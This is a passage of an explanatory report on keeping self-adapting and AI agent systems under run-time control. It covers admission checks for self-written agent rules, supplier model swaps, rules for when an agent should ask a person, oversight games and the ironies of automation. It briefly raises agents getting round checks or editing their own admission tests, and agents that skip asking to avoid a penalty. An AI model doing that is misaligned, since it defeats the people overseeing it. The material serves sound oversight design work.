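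The monitor's information may also be wrong. A faulty navigation sensor could make Auto GCAS pull an aircraft towards the ground, so the system must not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This avoids a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot unprotected. The travel firm's payment software should instead refuse all payments if it loses the spending record, because a delayed booking usually does little harm.

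Some situations have no safe fallback. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling, when the manoeuvre could cause an accident. For the home-care company, blocking a suspicious message from a medical service may be as dangerous as passing it on if the patient really needs an ambulance. A switch helps there only if the company has prepared a third option, such as a nurse who can telephone the patient.

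False alarms can lead people to turn a protection off. In a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the system not intervening unnecessarily, and also on familiar manoeuvres and on training that demonstrated its reliability. The acceptable rate of false alarms varies between systems. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a minor annoyance, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone. A travel firm that blocked one booking in ten would probably come under pressure to loosen its limits.

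Effects may also spread beyond what the monitor covers. In the Iberian blackout, for instance, the relays' limits applied to individual plants, not the grid. The travel firm can block an agent's next message, but it cannot retrieve passport details a hotel has already received, or undo what another company's agent did in response to an earlier message. Preventing effects like these requires a check before the action.

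Run-time assurance is also an extra system that someone has to build and verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it adds cost, components that can fail and openings for attackers. They advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can fully verify the main controller. If most of the travel firm's customers book the same few routes, an ordinary booking program may be enough for those trips, and the firm could keep the AI agent for the ones that need it.

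## How changes are checked while the system runs

A spending cap still limits the travel agent after the agent changes, but the firm's earlier tests of how well it books travel may no longer apply. If the agent gives itself a new instruction, or the provider replaces the model, the firm is running a different system from the one it tested. A person or a program has to decide whether the changed system is good enough to use, often while it keeps running.

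### Three kinds of change

What people have approved in advance depends on who makes the change.

| Change | Example | What people approved | What they did not approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system chooses among options its designers foresaw | The home-care system switches to another medical service | The goals, the options and the conditions for using them | The particular choice at a particular moment |
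| The system rewrites its own rules | The travel agent adds an instruction about which flights to avoid | The goals and, at best, a test that new rules must pass | The new rule |
| An outside owner alters a part | The provider replaces the travel firm's model | The contract and the version they tested | The new version |

Whether a changed system also needs fresh legal approval is a separate question.

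Designers can check foreseen options before the system uses them. Weyns and Andersson (2023) describe the limits of such choices in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*. They define a system's *operational design domain*, the range of conditions people built it for, as the set of pairs (u, c) for which the system, in context c, provides a level of usefulness u that meets its requirements and constraints.

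One example is a network of battery-powered sensors with three power settings. When interference is light (−5 decibels) and the network has to deliver 5 packets a second, the managing system chooses minimum power, and the network lasts 5 to 8 years. If demand rises to 20 packets a second, the system switches to medium power, and the network lasts 3 to 5 years. If interference worsens to −20 decibels, the system switches to maximum power, and the network lasts only 1 to 3 years. Nobody has to approve these switches because the designers planned for them. But no setting can deliver 40 packets a second, so that rate requires a new design, which the earlier approval does not cover.

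Even options that the designers foresaw can combine in ways that nobody has tested. If each of ten sensors could be set separately to one of three power levels, there would be 59,049 combinations, and the designers would probably test only some of them.

### Admission checks

When a system writes its own rules, people cannot approve each rule in advance, but they can set a test that every rule must pass. This is an *admission check*. Suppose the travel agent booked a flight that landed after the customer's meeting had started. The check might go as follows:

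1. **Propose a change.** The agent writes a new rule: always book the earliest flight of the day.
2. **Replay the failure.** A separate program gives the agent the same request again, with the new rule in force and payment switched off. The agent now chooses a flight that arrives in time.
3. **Test behaviour that must not get worse.** The program also replays requests that the agent handled well before. One customer asked for the cheapest fare, and the agent now chooses an expensive flight at dawn.
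4. **Accept or reject.** The program rejects the rule, because fixing one failure does not make up for causing another.
5. **Keep a way back.** If the program accepts a rule, it records the evidence and keeps the previous set of rules so that staff can restore it.

The agent could then propose a narrower rule, such as checking the arrival time against any appointment the customer mentions. This rule would probably pass the test. The agent must not be able to edit the test, the stored requests or the record of accepted rules, because that would let it approve its own changes.

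### An experiment with agents that modify themselves

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built an admission check of this kind for AI agents, described in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent changes only a set of written rules that it can look up while it works. After each turn, an outside program scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It reports a problem if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best value or stalls below 0.5 for ten readings. If a closer look at the latest step confirms the problem, the program stores the session for replay. The agent can then read the report and write a new rule.

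The program replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two with behaviour to protect. It accepts the rule if

**the target score rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session, and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.**

If replay is impossible, the program uses a weaker *forward trial*. It monitors the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. This trial does not test any protected behaviour, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere.

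The researchers compared agents with and without this system on three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The tests included 168 long AppWorld tasks, which agents carry out through apps, and 10 Terminal-Bench tasks, which involve typing commands to a computer. They also included τ²-bench customer-service conversations, 50 for an airline and 114 for a retailer. The agents used two OpenAI models (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5). Each agent tried every task four times. Counting the airline and retail tasks separately, the four models gave 16 comparisons.

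The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the program accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. It based 383 of the rejections on replay. In 211 of those (55%), the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but made protected behaviour worse. The other 172 rules had not fixed the failure. The program also accepted about 420 rules based on replay, so roughly 630 rules fixed their own failure under replay, and a third of those made protected behaviour worse. A firm that kept every rule that fixed its original failure would have kept those 211 too.

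The true rate of harm could be higher, because two protected sessions are a small sample of an agent's work and replay will miss some damage. It could also be lower, because an agent may do worse on a second attempt by chance. With four scores and up to five sessions, the program can make up to 20 comparisons, and a drop in one is enough to reject a rule. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. They attribute the other 679 rejections to forward trials, which is hard to reconcile with their table of how the program reached its verdicts. The table lists only 439 forward-trial events outside Terminal-Bench, and the program rejected nothing on Terminal-Bench.

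The experiment is good evidence that fixing the original failure is not enough reason to keep a rule. It is weaker evidence that the admission check improves an agent's work. Agents with the system scored higher on task completion in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723.

The comparison also cannot separate the benefit of checking rules from the benefit of writing them, because no group of agents kept every rule without a check. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the program accepted all 70 proposed rules, and the average scores still rose.

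Rules that pass separately can also do harm together. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked on AppWorld, the system's advantage over the unmodified agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or their growing number may have distracted the model. The program had a separate test for the whole set of rules, but the test replayed only stored failures and looked for drops of at least 0.05 in a single session, so it could miss a small decline spread over many tasks. An operator could limit the number of rules and regularly compare the agent with its original version on new tasks.

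With the checks, running the agents also cost 1.72 times as much overall, and tasks took about twice as long on Terminal-Bench and four to nine times as long on the other benchmarks. A new rule takes effect during its trial, so an agent doing live work could act on a bad rule before the program rejects it. Deleting the rule would not refund a ticket the agent had already bought. The travel firm should therefore test new rules on copies of past requests, perhaps overnight. The experiment assumes that agents will not try to get around the check, so the firm would also need protection against that.

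### Systems that redesign themselves

Some researchers want systems to make much larger changes. Weyns, Bäck and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* that computer systems will eventually become too complex for people to manage every redesign. They propose *self-evolving* systems, which would change their own structure to handle conditions their designers did not anticipate. People would supply new components and could set constraints or state preferences, but they would no longer be involved in each redesign.

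Weyns and Andersson show how this might work for the sensor network. Its managers set a target of 20 to 40 packets a second with interference as bad as −20 decibels. In a catalogue, the system finds a radio module that, according to its data sheet, supports up to 50 packets a second and tolerates interference of −30 decibels. The system adds the module to a model of itself and tests the new design in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the running network. If the design meets the target, the system installs the module. If the system is already outside its operational design domain, it must first move to a safe state.

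In this plan, people approve the target and the test but not the design. Weyns and Andersson call their proposal exploratory and partly speculative, and some of its weaknesses are already clear. A data sheet is only a supplier's claim, and a sandbox test covers only the conditions someone thought to include. The system may also come to depend on another ungoverned part without anyone having chosen it. For now, it seems wiser to let the system search and test but have an engineer approve the installation, since few redesigns are too urgent to wait for approval.

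### Renewing the evidence

A system may stop meeting its requirements even if nobody changes its rules or design, for example because a supplier becomes less reliable. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes *perpetual assurances*, in which people and the system keep producing evidence throughout the system's life that it meets its requirements.

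Some evidence is easier to get once the system is running. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that many values which could vary during development are fixed at run time, so there are fewer cases to check. The home-care company's developers have to consider every medical service the system might use, but the running system can check just the one it is using.

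A full analysis may still take too long to repeat after every change. One solution that Weyns and colleagues describe is to do the difficult part in advance. Engineers derive a formula and leave blanks for values that the system will measure later. Suppose the home-care system calls Alarm 3 first and then Alarm 2 if the first call fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that both calls fail is

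**failure rate of Alarm 3 × failure rate of Alarm 2.**

With failure rates of 18% and 4%, the result is 0.72%, which is within the company's limit of 0.8%. If the monitor finds that Alarm 2 now fails 5% of the time, the result rises to 0.9%, and the system needs a new plan. The system can repeat this calculation every minute, but an engineer still has to look for shared causes of failure and replace the formula if they find any.

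Weyns and colleagues set strict requirements for this process. The system must update its evidence before it does anything that the old evidence does not cover, and the checks must not interfere with its normal work. People must be able to read and audit the results. There must also be evidence that the tools used to produce the evidence work correctly.

Engineers often organise such evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *ACCESS* (2024) describes an autonomous vehicle's safety case, which uses live sensor data to test whether a claim about hardware faults still holds. But according to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), safety cases usually reflect what engineers knew when they designed the system, and providing sufficient assurance for autonomous drones is still a challenge.

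### Certificates for parts that meet at run time

Evidence is harder to prepare when nobody knows which parts a system will contain. A farmer may connect one company's tractor to another company's baler, a machine that rolls cut hay into bales and can take control of the tractor's speed and steering. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) report in *WAP* that manufacturers offered this function only for fixed pairs of machines, because there were too many possible combinations to analyse in advance.

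One proposal is to use *conditional safety certificates*, or *ConSerts*. Each machine carries a certificate that safety experts have approved and other machines can read. The certificate lists *guarantees* (safety properties the machine can provide), *demands* (guarantees it needs from other machines) and *runtime evidence* (facts to check during use, such as the machine's location). The machine may give a guarantee only while the demands and evidence required for it are satisfied.

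A simplified version of their example has two parts, a tractor and a baler. One danger is that the tractor, stopped to release a bale, might start moving by itself. The farming industry's safety standard grades protection against such faults, and grade d is stricter than grade c. In the example, the tractor needs grade d near houses, where people are more likely to be present, but grade c is enough elsewhere.

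The tractor's certificate guarantees one of these grades. The baler's certificate allows three levels of operation:

- full automation anywhere, if the tractor guarantees grade d;
- full automation away from houses, if the tractor guarantees at least grade c and a reliable position reading confirms the location;
- restricted operation in all other cases, without automatic steering or starting from a standstill.

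| Tractor's guarantee | Position reading | Baler's operation |
|---|---|---|
| Grade d | Near houses | Full automation |
| Grade c | Away from houses | Full automation |
| Grade c | Near houses | Restricted |
| Grade c | No reliable reading | Restricted |

The experts can approve all of these outcomes without knowing which tractor the farmer will buy. If the farmer takes a grade c tractor from a remote field to one beside a playground, the baler switches to restricted operation without needing a new approval.

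*Overture*, a guide from Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute that works on ConSerts, describes two checks. When the machines connect, software compares their demands and guarantees to see whether they could work together safely. While they operate, a monitor in each machine keeps checking whether the conditions hold. The monitor takes a majority vote of recent readings, so a single faulty reading does not change the result.

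Checking conditions during use can also avoid unnecessary caution. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply the idea to a truck that automatically follows another truck closely to save fuel. The safe gap is the distance the follower travels before it reacts, plus its braking distance, minus the leader's braking distance. Suppose both trucks are travelling at 20 metres per second, the follower can brake at 5 m/s² or more, and the leader can brake at no more than 6 m/s². If the follower takes 0.2 seconds to react and does not speed up during that time, the safe gap is

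**20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 5) − 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 10.7 metres.**

If bad weather slows the radio link so that the reaction takes 0.5 seconds, the gap rises to 16.7 metres. A conditional certificate can allow the shorter gap while the link is fast, whereas a fixed one would have to require the longer gap in all weather.

Some of these checks can rely partly on people. *Dynamic Safety Certification* (Möhrle, 2020) describes an automatic process for groups of trucks and a process that involves a safety engineer when a factory rearranges its machines. This difference seems sensible because a factory can usually wait for an engineer, while trucks that meet on the road cannot.

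ConSerts depend on shared definitions across an industry, because software can match a demand to a guarantee only if both companies use the terms in the same way. Machines that are safe separately may be dangerous together, so experts have to foresee these dangers and include suitable conditions. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that ConSerts were not mature enough for all the uses they had in mind. The method is also better suited to brakes than to AI models. A model provider could guarantee a maximum response time, but any expert would find it hard to certify that the model will always interpret a customer's request correctly.

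### When a supplier changes a part

Most suppliers do not provide such certificates, and Weyns and colleagues warn that a supplier may change a component without telling the owner of the larger system. An operator can reduce this risk by negotiating with suppliers how changes will be delivered.

The most useful arrangement is probably a *fixed version*. The travel firm names the version of the model that it has tested, and the provider keeps supplying it until the firm asks for another. The firm can put the new version through an admission check before using it. This only postpones the change, because the provider may eventually withdraw the old version, and the firm may miss security fixes in the meantime. The firm should also ask exactly what is fixed, since the provider could change the filters or other software around the model without changing its weights.

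Advance notice helps only if it gives the firm time to test the new version, correct any problems and switch. If testing alone takes two weeks, seven days' notice is too short.

In a *staged release*, the firm sends only a small share of its work to the new version at first. Suppose the firm makes 2,000 bookings a day, the new version raises the share of faulty bookings from 1% to 3%, and customers take a week to complain. If the firm switches completely, it will make 14,000 bookings in that week, with about 280 more faulty ones than usual. If it sends only 5% of bookings to the new version, that version will make 700, of which about 21 will be faulty instead of the usual 7. That increase is still large enough to reveal the problem, but a much rarer fault might not show up in such a small trial.

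*Rollback*, a return to the earlier version, is possible only if the provider still offers that version. The firm should make sure that the earlier version stays available until the trial ends and can read any data saved by the new one. Rollback stops further mistakes of the same kind, but staff still have to find and correct the faulty bookings.

A small customer may get none of these arrangements. It can still look for changes by sending the model a fixed set of test requests every day and checking the answers. Suppose an unannounced update causes the model to fail on 2% of the customer's requests. A test set of 50 randomly chosen requests would have a 64% chance of including at least one that fails (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a set of 200 would have a 98% chance. These tests can detect a change only after it has taken effect, and normal variation in the model's answers may cause false alarms.

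If the tests suggest a problem, the firm can lower the agent's spending limit, pass more bookings to employees or switch to another model it has already tested. This may be enough for a travel firm, whose mistakes mostly cost money, but not for a service that adjusts a patient's medication.

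## When the system should ask a person

A travel firm that uses a software agent to handle bookings cannot have employees check all of them. If the agent handles 2,000 bookings a day and each check takes five minutes, checking them all would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. If the agent passed on only 3% of the bookings, one person could check them in five hours, but this helps only if that 3% includes most of the mistakes. The firm has to decide when the agent should ask a person and what that person should do.

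### Where a person can take part

People can enter the feedback loop at any step, and each role requires different knowledge. In the home-care company, for example:

| Role | Example | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goals | A medical director decides how many alarm calls may fail | What patients need, what a failure costs, and whether old goals still make sense |
| Supply information | A nurse reports that a patient's sensor has come loose | The facts on the spot, but not how the system works |
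| Choose a plan | An engineer picks one of three replacement services | What each option would lead to, and which options the system has left out |
| Approve a plan | A nurse accepts or rejects a change of dose | Enough about the patient to reach a judgment without the system's advice |
| Carry out a plan | A technician replaces a broken device | How to do the job, and how soon it has to be done |
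| Watch, with a veto | A supervisor sees the system switching services and can cancel | What the system is about to do, what is normal, and how much time is left to stop it |

*If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?* (Elkhatib and Elhabbash, 2021) gives several reasons to keep people involved even when a system learns by itself. A person may know something that the system cannot measure, such as that a factory's workers are on strike. People can also weigh values like fairness, make grave decisions such as pronouncing a patient dead, and check from time to time that the system is still pursuing the right goals. The paper is a short argument without experiments, and better software may take over some of these tasks. Checking the goals is the hardest task to hand over, because a system that judges everything by its goals has no separate standard for judging the goals themselves.

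*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of ways to combine human and machine decisions, defines approval as accepting or rejecting a machine's output on the basis of the input, the output and the person's own expertise. It adds that the person often has no access to the machine itself. With a rented model they never do, so they have to make up for this with their own knowledge. A nurse approving a proposed dose, for example, also needs to see the reading that led to it and the patient's history, because otherwise she has nothing to compare the dose with.

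A system can wait for a person to approve its plan, or it can go ahead unless a person vetoes it. If the person is away, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that only allows a veto carries out its plan. Requiring approval is therefore safer unless waiting is dangerous, in which case a veto is safer.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third position, *over the loop*, to *in the loop* and *on the loop*, and recommends combining all three according to the stakes. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results, so they learn of harm to an individual late. In the travel firm, a manager could review the totals each month, an employee could watch the day's bookings, and someone could approve every booking above €400 or for a child travelling alone.

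### A rule for asking

A fixed threshold like €400 is easy to apply but ignores how likely the agent is to be wrong. A better rule compares what the system can expect with and without a person's help. It needs five quantities:

- *S*, the stakes, is the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one.
- *m* is the chance that the system decides correctly by itself.
- *h* is the chance that the person decides correctly.
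- *p* is the chance that the person answers in time.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the delay.

If the system doesn't ask, its decision is worth *m* × *S* on average. If it asks, the person decides with probability *p*. Otherwise the system makes the decision it would have made anyway. Asking is then worth

**p × h × S + (1 − p) × m × S − c.**

Subtracting *m* × *S* gives the net benefit of asking, so the system should ask if

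**p × (h − m) × S > c.**

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a person answers in time, the person is right 95% of the time, the system is right 85% of the time, and the stakes are €10,000. The expected gain from asking is 0.6 × 0.10 × €10,000 = €600. If the delay costs €800, the system should decide by itself. If the stakes are €100,000 and the delay still costs €800, the gain is €6,000 and the system should ask. The gain equals the cost of the delay when the stakes are about €13,300.

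Delay often does more harm when more is at stake, so high stakes do not always favour asking. In this example, the gain from asking is 6% of the stakes. If the harm from delay is 8% of the stakes, as it might be for a patient whose condition is worsening, the system should never ask, however high the stakes are. If people are too slow to meet the time condition, *p* is zero and asking gains nothing.

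The rule depends above all on the system being able to estimate its accuracy in the case at hand, not just on average. Suppose 80% of bookings are easy and the agent gets 95% of them right, while the other 20% are hard and it gets only 45% right. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, so if it applied the rule using that average, it would never ask at stakes of €10,000. But if the person is right 95% of the time on both kinds, asking about a hard booking gains 0.6 × 0.50 × 10,000 = €3,000, well above the cost of €800. An agent that could recognise the hard bookings should therefore ask about all of them.

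An agent that cannot recognise hard cases will make its worst mistakes without asking. If it estimates its accuracy at 95% on a booking where its true accuracy is 45%, asking appears to offer no gain, so it goes ahead. Ungoverned parts make this a particular danger, because a supplier's change can make a case hard without making it look unusual.

The rule also assumes that all wrong decisions are equally harmful, but failing to send an ambulance is much worse than sending one unnecessarily. In such cases the operator can compare the expected loss from the system's decision with the expected loss from the person's. The rule treats each request separately, although a person who receives many requests will answer fewer of them in time. It also needs a realistic figure for *h*, which depends on how well people review a machine's work under ordinary conditions. Some regulators require approval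 for certain decisions, so an operator may have to ask a person even when the calculation favours not asking.

### A formal model of the person

The rule represents the person by only two probabilities. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, calculate such probabilities from a description of the person. Their example is DCAS, commercial software that collects readings from sensors at wind and solar plants. When a plant adds more sensors than the active computers can handle, the system has to activate another computer.

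The system can add a computer automatically, but it can then attach only the new sensors to it. A human operator can also rearrange the old sensors. The automatic method lets the system process 80 more requests a second and the human method 150 more, at the same running cost, but the operator is slower and may fail. In the mixed strategy, the system texts the operator, waits 50 seconds, and uses the automatic method if the problem remains.

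The model describes the operator under three headings:

- *Opportunity* is whether the operator can do the job at all, which here means being on site and not busy.
- *Willingness* falls with stress, measured from 0 to 10. It equals (10 − stress) / 10.
- *Capability* depends on training, measured from 0 to 1. It is 1 if training is above 0.8 and equals the training level between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4 it is only a third of the training level.

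If the operator has the opportunity, the chance of success is willingness times capability. An operator with a stress level of 2 and training of 0.7 succeeds 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). At the same stress level, an operator with training of 0.3 succeeds 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1).

Cámara and colleagues model the problem as a turn-based game with elements of chance. The system and its operator act as one player, and the environment is the other. A program called PRISM-games calculates the highest total score that the system and operator can guarantee, whatever the environment does. The score is weighted 80% to performance and 20% to cost. In this example the environment only lets time pass, so the results do not show how the strategies would cope with a hostile or unlucky environment.

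The researchers repeated the calculation for many combinations of stress and training:

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always use the automatic method | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Use whichever is better for the operator's stress and training | 118.17 |

Asking a person was better in about 45% of the combinations. It was never better when the operator's training was below 0.4 or their stress was above 8. With full training and the lowest stress, asking scored more than 140.

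The paper reports an average improvement of 8.93 points, or nearly 8%, over either fixed strategy, but this figure is the average gap between the better and the worse strategy for each combination. Choosing the better strategy for each combination would gain 5.42 points (4.8%) for an operator who always uses the automatic method and 3.51 points (3.1%) for one who always asks a person.

Even these gains depend on assumptions. The averages give every combination of stress and training equal weight, although a real control room might employ only well-trained people. The formulas for willingness and capability are illustrations, and the researchers left experiments with people for later. A working system would also have to measure the operator's stress, which is difficult and which employees may resent. Still, cruder information may provide much of the benefit. A system that records only who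 is on site, who is busy and who has finished the training can avoid its least useful requests.

### People and machines as a team

Engineers in industry mostly want people to supervise self-adaptive systems, according to Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*. Twenty researchers drew up the guidelines at a conference, using a survey of 113 practitioners. The researchers conclude that people should not take part in adaptation all the time, because they would become a bottleneck. People should instead be "on the loop", supervising the system to make sure that it is trustworthy and that others neither misuse it nor stop using it. The paper does not report how many practitioners held this view, so it is better evidence of why some prefer supervision than of how many do.

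A supervisor who rarely acts still needs to understand what is happening. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the feedback loop with this in mind. The researchers work on drones that help emergency crews search for people in rivers. Suppose a drone finds someone in the water and could drop a flotation device. With a person in the loop, the drone asks before dropping it. With a person on the loop, the drone decides to drop it, and the person may cancel. In a *team*, the person and the drone combine what they know. For example, the person may know that the crew is about to pull the victim into a boat and that a falling device could get in the way.

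The redesign adds something to every step of the loop:

- The **monitor** also records what people are doing, including their workload and how fast they respond.
- The **analysis** gives people a continuously updated view of each drone's task and its reasons, because a still picture of a moving drone is out of date within seconds.
- In **planning**, people can change the plan or add information, such as that the victim is wearing a red sweater. The system can also plan how to deal with people, for instance by sending fewer alerts when responses slow down.
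- In **execution**, people and drones each carry out the tasks they are better at.
- The shared **knowledge** includes what people can do at each moment, so the screen can disable a button when its command is no longer possible.

The drone uses two scores to decide when to ask a crew member. One is the estimated probability that it has correctly identified a person. The other, a reliability score, measures how far to trust that estimate, given the image quality and how closely the scene resembles the drone's training data. The reliability score addresses the rule's main weakness, which is that the drone can assign a high probability to a wrong identification in unfamiliar conditions. If the reliability score is low, the drone alerts a crew member, who checks the video and confirms or rejects the sighting.

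If nobody answers within a set time, the system records the failure and the drone decides by itself. This lets the search continue, but it returns the decision to a drone that has just classified its own judgment as unreliable. So the rule should also limit what the drone may do when nobody answers. For example, it could allow the drone to keep circling and filming the possible victim, which does little harm if the drone is wrong, but not to leave the area.

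People and machines can also work against each other. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which an automatic system acted on a false reading and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In a milder case, sunlight reflected from a river could cause a drone's height sensor to give a false reading, so the drone starts an emergency landing. A crew member orders it to climb, but when the drone resumes control it starts to land again. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest that the system should detect such a cycle and suspend the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. This seems right for a drone that a person can fly by radio, but it would not help if the person, rather than the drone, had misjudged the height.

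The framework comes from experience with one drone system, and the paper does not compare crews who used it with crews who did not. Its additions require data from inside the machine. A travel firm that rents its model can show employees which tools the agent is using, but it cannot check the agent's stated reasons.

### Agents that learn when to ask

Engineers can let an agent learn when to ask instead of writing a rule for it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) places a small decision layer around an existing agent and leaves the agent unchanged, which would suit a rented model. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the layer chooses between *play* (go ahead) and *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses between *trust* and *oversee*. The person can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action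 goes ahead.

Under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking provably cannot make the person worse off. First, a single function must track both sides' interests, so that when either side changes its behaviour, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the function. When the agent acts instead of asking, the person's payoff changes by as much as the function does, plus a private part. The second condition is that this private part does not fall, meaning that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the agent gains by acting alone, the function rises by the same amount, so the person's payoff rises by at least that much.

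The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, but then the result is true by definition. Writing a reward that includes everything the person cares about is the difficult part. Small differences can add up over time. If each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most 0.1 per step, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the proof guarantees only that the person loses no more than 40 points.

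In one experiment, an agent learned to cross a grid before the researchers added lava to its route. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 points each for asking and overseeing. For a single step, asking and overseeing were therefore worthwhile if together they lowered the chance of entering lava by more than 0.4 percentage points (0.2 / 50). The simulated person did not know the route and picked a random safe move. During training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps with intervention fell from about 50% to 28%.

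The other experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks with unclear instructions, such as a request to place a first trade with no amount given. The researchers trained one language model to decide when to ask and another to play the person. On tasks reserved for testing, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

These results show that two programs can learn to coordinate, but not that an agent can coordinate with a human. The simulated person never got tired, and the outcome was always safe when the agent asked and the person oversaw. The researchers had also decided in advance which steps were risky. Overman and Bayati say that tests with real people are still needed. Their design also gives the person no way to intervene when the agent does not ask, so an operator should combine it with limits that the agent cannot bypass.

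Even a well-timed request can fail if the person does not understand why the agent is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf's bracket is giving way, but the operator on the floor cannot see this. A safe grab is worth 430 points to her and a dangerous one costs 840. She thinks 30% of such grabs are dangerous, so she expects an average gain of

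**0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points.**

If she treats the robot's request as routine, she will approve it. The robot predicts this, so it doesn't ask, because asking would bring a 100-point penalty without changing her decision, and the stack falls.

If she and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has found a danger, she can tell from the request alone that she should stop the grab. The robot does not know how much she minds a fallen stack, but asking is worthwhile if there is more than about a 12% chance (100 / 840) that she would want to prevent it. Tong's result is mathematical, and the numbers are invented. In practice, the robot could report the damaged bracket if its designers had given it a way to do so. A software agent that asks an employee to approve a travel booking should likewise state the possible problem, for example that two hotels have the same name. If the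 agent sends a request for every booking, the requests stop being useful as warnings.

None of this removes the need for the agent to judge its own reliability. Some methods measure it from results. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) mentions KnowNo, a system that calls for human oversight when a statistically calibrated measure of its uncertainty is too high. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust an agent's caution after every action. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models or simple rules, score each action the agent is considering. The more their scores differ from those they give to a safe default, such as deferring to a person, the larger the penalty on the action. The level of caution, λ, determines how much the penalty counts. It changes by

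**η × (loss − α)**

where the loss can be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm to about 5% at most.

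The method does not require knowing the agent's accuracy in advance, and its guarantee holds even if conditions change. In tests on software repair and on games that record unethical choices, the rates of harm were close to the targets. But the guarantee requires a default that is actually safe, and it covers the average over many actions rather than each action. The system also learns only after harm has occurred.

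The travel firm could accept a small rate of faulty bookings, but if complaints arrive a week late, every correction will be late too. An employee could find errors sooner by checking a random sample of bookings every day. If the agent's accuracy were about 85%, 200 checks would be enough to estimate it to within roughly 5 percentage points. By recording which bookings were wrong, the firm could also begin to learn which kinds the agent should ask a person about.

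## How well people supervise systems that run themselves

When a system should ask a person depends on how often that person decides correctly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, gives reasons to expect people to make worse decisions as automation improves. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

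Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, in a few actions. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects, and then cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was wrong. People usually take over after something has gone wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual and they are out of practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on skills their staff had learned by running them by hand, which later staff would never acquire.

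An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Staff who ran plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without that knowledge.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more factors, the person cannot check the decisions as the computer makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

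Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The home-care company's feedback loop might replace each failed alarm service with another so smoothly that nobody learns of the problem until the last service fails. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

### Taking over after a failure

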